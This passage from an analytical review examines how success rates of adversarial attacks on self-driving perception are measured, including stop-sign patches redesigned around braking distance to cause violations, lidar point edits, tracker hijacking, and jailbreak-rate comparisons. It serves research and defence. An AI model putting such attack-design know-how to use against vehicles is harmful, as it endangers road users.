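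The researchers simulated the stripes in software by swapping colour values in chosen rows. They checked the simulation against 300 images from an earlier physical attack, for which a team including three of them had rephotographed 100 pictures at three signal strengths. Across 12 detectors, they found no significant difference between the drops in mAP caused by the real and simulated stripes. With so few detectors, this is weak evidence that the two are equivalent, though the drops did follow the same trend.

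For the main test, they added stripes to street photos from BDD100K, a public driving dataset. A mild attack added 1 to 6 stripes, a moderate one 7 to 12 and a severe one 13 to 20. They tested three models that both detect vehicles and mark the drivable area of the road, using mAP50 for detection and mean IoU for segmentation. The table gives the relative drops, averaged over the three models:

| Condition | Detection, mild | Detection, moderate | Detection, severe | Drivable area, severe |
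|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clear | 14% | 41% | 66% | 13% |
| Partly cloudy | 14% | 45% | 66% | 13% |
| Overcast | 10% | 40% | 64% | 12% |
| Rainy | 12% | 37% | 56% | 11% |
| Snowy | 11% | 34% | 62% | 13% |
| City street | 10% | 36% | 59% | 13% |
| Residential | 12% | 38% | 61% | 13% |
| Highway | 22% | 53% | 71% | 14% |

The result is clearest for highways, where detection drops most at every strength and the scores under attack are the lowest of the three kinds of scene. Liao and colleagues suggest that models rely less on fine detail in simple surroundings. Highway vehicles may also be farther away and so easier for a stripe to cover, but the study doesn't test either explanation.

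The results for weather are less reliable. Liao and colleagues write that detection drops least in snow, but this is true only of the moderate attack. The drop is smallest in overcast scenes for the mild attack and in rain for the severe one. Even the moderate result depends on one odd score. HybridNets scores 0.575 in snow, far above YOLOP's 0.467, although the two models score within 0.02 of each other in all other weather. If the 0.575 should have been 0.475, the average drop in snow would be 37.8% instead of 33.5%, and the smallest drop would be 36.9%, in rain.

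The clean and attacked scores also come from different photos. The researchers randomly split the images for each condition into four groups, left one group clean and attacked the other three. The snowy and rainy groups have fewer than 200 images each, so one group could easily contain harder scenes than another. Because no image appears both with and without the stripes, nobody can tell which vehicles the attack hid. The attack was applied only in software, so the researchers could have avoided both problems by applying all three strengths to every image.

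Their description of the results mixes two kinds of percentage. For HybridNets in clear weather, they write that a severe attack decreases mAP50 by 50.50%. The score falls from 0.755 to 0.250, a drop of 50.5 percentage points, or 66.9% in relative terms. Their tables of averages use the relative drop.

Relative drops can be misleading for comparing conditions, as well as models. Under a moderate attack, all three models score lower at night than in daytime. But their average drop is smaller at night (39.1%, against 39.8% in daytime), which makes them look slightly more robust at night.

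The table also doesn't show that detection is five times as vulnerable as segmentation, because mean IoU may stay well above zero even when segmentation fails. Suppose 20% of an image is drivable and the mean covers two classes, drivable area and background. A model that finds no drivable area has an IoU of 0 for drivable area and 0.80 for background, so its mean IoU is 0.40. From a clean score of 0.90, the largest drop this failure could cause is 56%. A 13% drop would be nearly a quarter of that.

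A small drop in score can also hide a dangerous error. Liao and colleagues give an example where the attack makes a model mark the lanes for oncoming traffic as drivable. The error affects few pixels, but a car that followed the result would drive into oncoming vehicles.

### Lidar results without the subtraction

Some researchers report what remains of the score instead of what the attack removed. Anagnostopoulos, Kapsali and colleagues (2025), in *Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, use the mAP ratio:

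mAP ratio = mAP under attack ÷ clean mAP

Unlike with an ASR, a lower ratio means a stronger attack. The researchers tested SECOND, a model that detects objects in 3D from lidar points, on five minutes of simulated driving in CARLA. Their attacks edit the lidar data directly, so they aren't physical. One attack moves every point slightly, another adds 300 points, and a third deletes the points that matter most for detection.

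| Attack | mAP ratio | Relative drop | Chamfer distance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Move points by up to 3 cm | 93.3% | 6.7% | 0.0018 |
| Move points by up to 10 cm | 73.2% | 26.8% | 0.0153 |
| Add 300 points, each shifted by up to 50 cm | 78.5% | 21.5% | 0.0013 |
| Delete 1% of points | 91.8% | 8.2% | 0.0704 |

The Chamfer distance measures how much the attack changes the data. It takes the squared distance from each point in the original data to the nearest point in the attacked data, and vice versa, then averages the distances in each direction and adds the two averages.

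Anagnostopoulos and colleagues conclude that moving existing points harms the detector more than adding new ones, but this conclusion depends on how strong they made each attack. In their main comparison, moving points by up to 10 cm caused a larger drop than adding points, and it also changed the data about 12 times as much, measured by Chamfer distance. When they moved points by only 3 cm, the change was about the same size as that from adding points, and the drop was 6.7% instead of 21.5%.

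The paper also doesn't report the clean mAP, so readers can't tell from the ratio how well the detector works under attack. If the clean score were 0.90, a ratio of 73.2% would mean a score of 0.66 under attack, and if it were 0.50, the score would be 0.37. An average drop also doesn't show how badly the attack affects individual scenes. Deleting 1% of the points lowers the overall score by only 8.2%, but in one of the paper's examples it makes the detector miss the object.

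### Conditions for comparing two rates

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines when a difference between two success rates supports a conclusion about which system is safer or which attack is stronger. Its examples are jailbreaks, prompts that try to make a language model comply with harmful requests, but the reasoning also applies to perception models. The paper treats a published ASR as an estimate of an underlying quantity, much as the survival rate in a medical trial estimates the rate for all patients. It gives two conditions that together justify a comparison.

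The condition they call *conceptual coherence* is that the underlying quantities must be worth comparing. Nobody would judge a drug by comparing its two-year survival rate with the three-year rate for another. Yet Chouldechova and colleagues found something similar in a study that reported success rates of 89% for one jailbreak and 31% for another. The 89% counted a request as a success if the most promising of 392 responses was harmful, while the 31% allowed only one response per request. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one in 392 is

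1 − 0.99³⁹² = 0.98

Most of the gap could therefore come from the number of attempts. Cao and colleagues count an image as a success if the attack hides any one person in it, which raises rates in the same way.

For perception models, comparing the roof decal's ASR of 76.8% against DeepLabv3 with ACTIVE's 72.2% against ATSS fails the condition, although both papers call the figure an ASR. The 76.8% is the share of vehicles that DeepLabv3 found without the decal but missed with it, while the 72.2% is a relative drop in mAP50. The closest equivalent for ACTIVE is the counted ASR of 47% to 50% estimated above from recall. Even using that figure would compare drone images with street-level views, and DeepLabv3's rate covers only the 27% of vehicles that it finds without the decal.

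The other condition, *measurement validity*, is that each rate must accurately measure its underlying quantity. Jailbreak studies often use software to judge whether a response is harmful, and the judge's mistakes can differ between systems. If the judge recognises a share t of the real successes and wrongly accepts a share f of the failures, then on average

measured ASR = t × true ASR + f × (1 − true ASR)

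Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both have a true rate of 50%. The judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. From these figures, t works out to 0.76 and f to 0.16 for the first system, and to 0.90 and 0.30 for the second. Measured rates may therefore not be comparable even when the judge is equally accurate on both systems.

Sato and Chen's lane tests have the same problem, because the drift rule can count failed attacks as successes. Their drawn line pushed the car out to the chosen side in 58% of trials with SCNN and 30% with PolyLaneNet, but without an attack the car strayed that far to one side or the other in 30% and 5% of drives, respectively. If those drifts were evenly split between left and right, the rule would count about 15% of failed attacks on SCNN and 2.5% of those on PolyLaneNet as successes.

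If the rule also recognises every real success, solving the formula gives true rates of about 50% for SCNN and 28% for PolyLaneNet. SCNN is still more vulnerable, but the gap shrinks from 28 percentage points to 22. This correction is possible only because Sato and Chen published each detector's results without an attack. Chouldechova and colleagues similarly recommend that jailbreak studies report the judge's error rates separately for each system and each attack.

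## Stop signs missed in frames and stop signs missed by cars

A detector can miss a stop sign in most frames as a car approaches it, and the car can still stop in time. An attack has *component-level* success when it causes an error in the perception model's output, and *system-level* success when it changes what the vehicle does, such as making it run the sign. In one set of simulated drives, an attack with a component-level success rate of 71.2% never made the car run the sign.

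### From a missed frame to a missed stop

Self-driving software usually passes detections to a tracker, which links detections of the same object from frame to frame. In the usual design, as described in *ControlLoc* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the tracker starts to follow an object only after the detector has found it in several frames in a row, and drops it only after the detector has missed it in several frames in a row. If these numbers are 4 and 40, and the camera takes 20 frames per second, the car keeps acting on a tracked stop sign until the detector has missed it for two seconds in a row.

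Distance matters too, because the car has to start braking some way before the line:

braking distance = speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

A car braking hard, at 6 metres per second squared, needs 10 metres to stop from 25 mph, 15 metres from 30 mph and 20 metres from 35 mph. The most important frames are those just before the car reaches this braking distance. Hiding the sign only at 40 metres has no effect if the detector finds it at 25 metres, and hiding it only at 5 metres is usually too late because the car is already braking.

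Short gaps in detection have little effect, even during braking. A car that releases its brakes for a tenth of a second is going only 0.6 metres per second faster than planned, and it can make up the difference by braking harder, unless it was already braking as hard as possible.

### Twenty frames

Suppose a car has 20 frames in which to notice a stop sign, and one detection is enough for it to remember the sign. An attack makes the detector miss the sign in each frame with probability 0.9. If the frames are independent, the chance that the car never sees the sign is

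0.9²⁰ = 0.12

The attack therefore succeeds in only 12% of approaches. A miss rate of 95% per frame would raise this to 36%, and 99% would raise it to 82%. Each extra frame lowers the attack's chance of success, whereas each extra person raises it when an attack needs to hide only one person among several.

Frames from one drive are not independent, however. If the detector misses the sign in every frame on 90% of approaches and in no frame on the rest, the attack succeeds 90% of the time. In a less extreme case, the detector might miss the sign in every frame on half of the approaches, when the sun is low, and in 80% of frames on the other half. The average miss rate per frame is still 90%, but the detector misses the sign in every frame on 51% of approaches.

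Distance can have the opposite effect. If the detector misses the sign in the first 18 frames of every approach and finds it in the last two, it again misses 90% of frames, but the car detects the sign every time. A per-frame rate of 90% is therefore compatible with any success rate per approach from 0% to 90%. Publishing the share of approaches with no detection at all would show how often the attack succeeds per approach, and this share can be computed from the existing raw footage.

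The 12% also depends on the car retaining the sign after a single detection. If its tracker needs four detections in a row, the chance of getting them in 20 independent frames is only about 0.2%, so the attack almost always succeeds. A tracker helps the car keep track of a sign it has already registered, but requiring several detections makes the sign harder to register.

### The survey of 2022

*SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 53 papers on attacks and defences for the AI in self-driving vehicles, nearly all from 2017 to 2021. Of the works it covered, 74.6% tested only the component under attack, which was usually a perception model. Only 7.4% of those on camera-based object detection included any system-level test, whereas every attack study in drone security research did.

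They also cite an estimate by Jia and colleagues (2020) that an attack on a detector can succeed in up to 98% of frames and still fail to affect tracking. Ma and colleagues describe the same estimate as a required success rate of at least 98% over 60 consecutive frames. If the frames were independent, a detector that missed an object in 98% of frames would have a 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%, chance of missing it in all 60. The estimate applies to a tracker with a long memory, so it isn't a general threshold. The survey's percentages describe the literature at the time. Some later studies, including *ControlLoc* and the work on sunlight stripes, do simulate whole drives.

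Shen and colleagues tested three stop-sign attacks in a simulator at five speeds from 10 to 30 mph, in three kinds of weather and three kinds of light. ShapeShifter made the detector miss the sign in more than 90% of frames within 10 metres, but it made the car run the sign only at 10 mph. The other two attacks never made the car run the sign, although at 10 mph each of the three attacks made the detector miss it in at least 50 frames in a row. The car had usually started tracking the sign before these misses began. At 10 mph, ShapeShifter could hide the sign for enough consecutive frames to make the tracker drop it.

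### Printed signs and simulated drives

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) made a more detailed comparison in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* They tested RP2, which is the sticker attack by Eykholt and colleagues adapted for detectors, and two later attacks, SIB and FTE. They reproduced RP2 and FTE themselves, and for SIB they used sign images supplied by its creators.

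They printed full-size signs, put them beside a real road and filmed them from 45 metres down to 4 metres. They divided this distance into nine ranges and measured how often each detector missed the sign in each range, using at least 400 frames per range. Then they simulated ten drives at each of three speeds: 25, 30 and 35 mph. In each frame, the software randomly deleted the sign from the detector's output with the probability they had measured for that distance. The simulated car also had a tracker, a route planner and speed control. A drive counted as a violation if the car crossed the stop line.

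The table gives the average miss rate over the nine ranges. Wang and colleagues publish the figures for attacked signs as attack success rates. The figures for an ordinary sign are derived from their detection rates by distance.

| Attack and detector | Missed, ordinary sign | Missed, attacked sign (published ASR) | Runs with a violation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RP2, YOLO v2 | 66.4% | 71.2% | 0% |
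| SIB, YOLO v3 | 44.5% | 53.1% | 0% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 44.5% | 53.3% | 0% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 26.0% | 41.0% | 0% |
| SIB, Faster R-CNN | 0.0% | 5.2% | 0% |

The component-level rates are much less impressive when compared with the miss rate for an ordinary sign. YOLO v2 never detects an ordinary sign beyond 20 metres, and five of the nine ranges are beyond that distance. RP2 raises the miss rate by less than 5 percentage points, so most of the 71.2% is due to distance. The gap between 71.2% and the system-level rate of zero exists mainly because the component-level rate is poorly defined, while the system-level rate is well defined.

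The ASR also depends on which distances are averaged. In a later study described below, Wang and other colleagues report the same miss rates for RP2 on YOLO v2 at each distance, but average them only up to 30 metres, which lowers the ASR from 71.2% to 56.8%.

Wang and colleagues attribute the lack of violations to how often the sign is detected just before the car reaches its braking distance. At 30 mph the car needs about 15 metres to stop. Between 15 and 20 metres from the sign, YOLO v3 detects the ordinary sign in every frame and the SIB sign in 90.4% of frames, so the tracker does not drop it.

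The later results leave out YOLO v2 above 25 mph and YOLO v3 at 35 mph because they include only speeds at which the car always stopped for an ordinary sign. This implies that the car sometimes failed to stop at the excluded speeds, but the main results list no violations for the ordinary sign at any speed. If only 25 mph is valid for YOLO v2, its reported rate of zero comes from ten runs, which are too few to rule out a true rate of up to 26%.

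The other weakness is that the simulation deletes detections independently in each frame. With a miss rate of 9.6%, the probability of six misses in a row is less than one in a million. On a real road, glare or a tree could cause the same number of misses in consecutive frames, and a tracker with a short memory would lose the sign. The simulation may therefore understate the number of violations.

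### Attacks designed around the braking distance

Wang and colleagues identify two faults in how the attacks were designed. The first concerns the size of the sign in the image. To make a patch work at different distances, the optimiser practises on signs of many sizes, and earlier attacks chose these sizes uniformly. But an object's size in an image is inversely proportional to its distance, so a car driving at constant speed sees mostly small signs. The sign doubles in size between 40 and 20 metres, and again between 20 and 10 metres, but the first doubling takes twice as long and fills twice as many frames. In general, the number of frames at size s is proportional to

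1 ÷ s²

The second fault is that the earlier attacks didn't concentrate on the distances that determine whether the car stops. Wang and colleagues limit the optimisation to these distances, which they call the system-critical range. It runs from the farthest distance at which the detector sometimes detects an ordinary sign to the braking distance.

They corrected both faults in three of the attacks, printed new signs and repeated the test:

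| Attack and detector | ASR, all distances | ASR, critical range | Violations at 25 mph | At 30 mph | At 35 mph |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| RP2, YOLO v2, original | 71.2% | 33.1% | 0% | – | – |
| RP2, YOLO v2, redesigned | 87.8% | 84.6% | 100% | – | – |
| FTE, YOLO v3, original | 53.3% | 33.8% | 0% | 0% | – |
| FTE, YOLO v3, redesigned | 70.4% | 65.6% | 40% | 100% | – |
| FTE, YOLO v5, original | 41.0% | 26.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
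| FTE, YOLO v5, redesigned | 62.3% | 57.4% | 10% | 80% | 100% |

The redesigned attacks raised the average violation rate from zero to about 72%. The ASR over all distances is a poor predictor of this increase. The original RP2 caused no violations, even though its overall ASR was higher than that of either redesigned version of FTE, which caused many. Within the critical range, every redesigned attack had a higher ASR than every original one.

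The 10% for YOLO v5 at 25 mph comes from a different patch, which the researchers made after the first redesigned patch caused no violations at that speed. The first redesigned patch hid the sign in only 4.3% of frames between 10 and 15 metres, just before the braking distance.

In tests by Shen and colleagues, the redesigned FTE attacks worked better at higher speeds, whereas ShapeShifter worked only at the lowest speed. The difference probably comes from the distance at which each attack works best. FTE hides the sign best from far away, and a faster car has to decide to stop when it is farther from the sign. ShapeShifter works well close up, where a slower car gives it more frames to hide the sign until the tracker drops it. A violation rate measured at one speed can't show which pattern an attack follows.

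The violation rate also depends on the simulated car's braking and tracker settings. With YOLO v5 at 35 mph, the original FTE attack caused no violations when the car braked at 6 metres per second squared. When Wang and colleagues reduced the deceleration to 3.4, the attack caused violations in 20% of runs with one tracker setting and 50% with another. Some of those violations might have happened without an attack, because at 3.4 the car needs 36 metres to stop, and YOLO v5 detects an ordinary sign in only a quarter of frames between 35 and 40 metres. Wang and colleagues report no violation rate for an ordinary sign at this setting.

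The original attacks also worked better against pedestrian detection. An existing adversarial T-shirt, designed without a model of the car, caused collisions in an average of 47% of simulated runs, and a redesigned one caused them in 82%. These results also lack a clean baseline, but they suggest that the lack of system-level effects is specific to the stop-sign attacks and conditions tested.

### Signs tested on commercial cars

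Researchers choose the tracker and the brakes in a simulation, but a car on sale comes with its own. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested printed signs on four cars from the 2023 or 2024 model years. They don't say which results belong to which car, but the four are among five models, the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

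They used the same three attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. They had no access to the cars' software, so they optimised each attack on YOLO v5 and again on Faster R-CNN, which gave six attacked versions of each sign. They drove each car past each version three times at 5 mph on the roof of a car park.

An attack succeeds if the car's display doesn't show the sign when it should. A stop sign has to appear before the car passes it, and a speed limit when the car passes it. This measure is closer to system-level success than a per-frame rate, because it includes whatever the car does with its detections before displaying them. But it doesn't measure whether the car stops.

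| Car and sign | Attacks that worked | Remembers a hidden sign? |
|---|---:|---|
| Car 1, stop | 0 of 6 | no |
| Car 2, stop | 2 of 6 | yes |
| Car 2, speed limit | 0 of 6 | yes |
| Car 3, speed limit | 0 of 6 | yes |
| Car 4, speed limit | 0 of 6 | yes |

Every car displayed the ordinary signs in every run. The RP2 attack made with Faster R-CNN and the SIB attack made with YOLO v5 both worked on Car 2's stop-sign display in all three runs. The other 28 combinations failed every time, so the overall rate is 6.67%. With only three runs per combination, the true rate for a combination that failed every time could still be as high as 63%.

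The average doesn't show which signs work on which car, and an attacker would care about that most. Someone who knows that the target is Car 2 could pick one of the two signs that work on it. FTE failed on every car, although the paper that introduced it had reported success against an unnamed commercial vehicle.

Wang and colleagues contrast the 6.67% with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original papers. The lower figure suggests that these attacks transfer poorly, but part of the gap comes from the change of measure, because a per-frame rate counts partial success. The low speed also makes it easier for the cars to detect the sign. At 5 mph, a car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 mph, so its camera has six times as many chances.

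They estimate that the results apply to "at least 33.2%" of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. This is too high because it counts all sales of five brands, while the study tested only one model from each of four brands, and only two of those cars could recognise stop signs.

### Memory for signs

The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment. The researchers showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, hid it for 20 to 60 seconds and then drove past the place where it had been. In every run, cars 2, 3 and 4 still reacted as if the sign were there. They seem to store a sign's type and location until they pass it, whereas an ordinary tracker drops an object within about three seconds.

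If a car has such a memory, one short lapse in a hiding attack makes the attack fail. Wang and colleagues suggest this may be a major reason for the low success rate, but their own results support the idea only weakly. All six attacks failed on Car 1, which has no such memory, and the only car on which any attack worked, Car 2, has one. Poor transfer from the academic detectors to the cars' own detectors could explain most of the failures even if no car had such a memory.

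The researchers also derive a formula that estimates the effect of memory from component-level results. They divide the approach into n stretches of equal length and call the per-frame success rates in these stretches f₁ to fₙ. If a car needs t seconds to memorise a sign, the number of chances to do so in each stretch is

k = length of stretch ÷ (speed × t)

A hiding attack has to succeed at every chance, so

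hiding success = f₁ᵏ × f₂ᵏ × … × fₙᵏ

An *appearing* attack, which makes the car see a sign that isn't there, needs to succeed only once:

appearing success = 1 − (1 − f₁)ᵏ × (1 − f₂)ᵏ × … × (1 − fₙ)ᵏ

Suppose an attack never works in the first half of the approach and always works in the second half. Its average per-frame success rate is 50%. If the car remembers what it has detected, the success rate is 0% for an attack that hides a real stop sign and 100% for one that makes a fake sign appear.

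The formula can reverse which of two attacks looks more successful. With full access to the detector, SIB's hiding attack had an average per-frame success rate of 87.1%, and its appearing attack had 29.1%. The formula gives 45.1% for hiding and 87.6% for appearing. For the RP2 and FTE hiding attacks, it gives 6.6% and 5.2%, compared with per-frame rates of 56.8% and 47.5%.

These estimates depend heavily on t, which nobody outside the car makers knows. The experiment showed that one second is enough for three of the cars, but it didn't establish the minimum. Wang and colleagues average over values of t from 0.05 to 1 second and over three speeds, so the 45.1% combines very different results. For SIB's hiding attack at 30 mph, the formula gives 70% if t is one second and less than 0.1% if t is 0.05 seconds.

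The formula also treats all the frames within one memorising period as a single event and different periods as independent. If conditions such as the light affect the whole approach, hiding will succeed more often than the formula predicts.

### Success rules for sequences

A success rule for sequences of frames can include the tracker without requiring a simulation of the whole car. *ControlLoc* describes a patch on the back of a vehicle that makes a detector draw its box slightly to one side. The tracker follows the false box and loses the real vehicle. The attack counts as a success if, when it ends, the detector's box around the real vehicle no longer matches any object the tracker is following. It still counts if the detector works perfectly from then on, because the tracker needs several more frames to register the vehicle again.

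Ma and colleagues report a success rate of 98.1% on recorded clips, with four detectors and four trackers. The attack needed only 2.8 frames on average, so a per-frame rate over the whole clip would have made it look very weak. With printed patches on a real car, it succeeded in 77.5% of 40 videos, and the tracker never lost the car when there was no patch.

The researchers then simulated whole drives and counted collisions and unnecessary emergency stops. One or the other happened in 81.3% of the 160 runs with an attack and in none of the runs without one. This is higher than the 77.5% success rate against perception alone, probably because the researchers fed the simulator the positions of trackers that the attack had already hijacked. If so, 81.3% is the chance of a dangerous outcome after a successful hijack, and the chance for the whole sequence is 0.775 × 0.813, or about 63%.

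*ReasonBreak* (May 2026), a study of attacks on driving models, defines success differently for two kinds of test. In an open-loop test, where the model's decisions don't affect the images it receives next, an attack succeeds if at least one of N attempts does. The success rate therefore rises with N, as it did for the jailbreak with 392 responses. In a closed-loop test, where each decision changes what the model sees next, the vehicle's deviation has to exceed that of the normal run over several consecutive steps.

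The closed-loop rule compares an attacked run with a normal one, just as lane-keeping drift is measured from the path without an attack, and it doesn't count a jump that lasts only one step. But if normal runs differ from one another, an attacked run could exceed one of them by chance, so applying the rule to two normal runs would be a useful control.

### The case for component-level rates

System-level tests are expensive and slow. Shen and colleagues put the price of a self-driving test vehicle at about $250,000. In the commercial study, three runs with each of 14 signs took more than two hours per car. Thirty runs with each would have taken at least ten hours, and the daylight would have changed in that time. A simulator is much cheaper, but its results depend on the tracker, brakes and speeds that the researchers choose. Recorded frames cost little to collect, and other researchers can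 run any detector on the same images.

Component-level results also help show where an attack fails. The miss rate of only 4.3% between 10 and 15 metres explains why the redesigned FTE patch failed at 25 mph and suggests where to improve it. Wang and colleagues can't explain why two attacks worked on Car 2's stop-sign display but none worked on its speed-limit display, because they can't see what the car's detector reported in each frame. They say their system-level measures don't make component-level ones worthless.

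System-level rates can also be too coarse to compare attacks. In the 2023 simulations, all five original combinations of attack and detector caused no violations, so the violation rate can't show which came closest. The same problem occurs near 100%. In the commercial study, a change to an appearing attack raised its average per-frame rate from 67.6% to 82.8%, but raised the estimated system-level rate only from 98.2% to 100%. The improvement could still matter a great deal for a car that needs several detections in a row instead of remembering a single one.

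Component-level results have these advantages only if a paper reports them by distance and alongside results for an ordinary sign. An engineer can then look up the miss rate just before another car's braking distance, or simulate that car's tracker, which a single average such as 71.2% doesn't allow.
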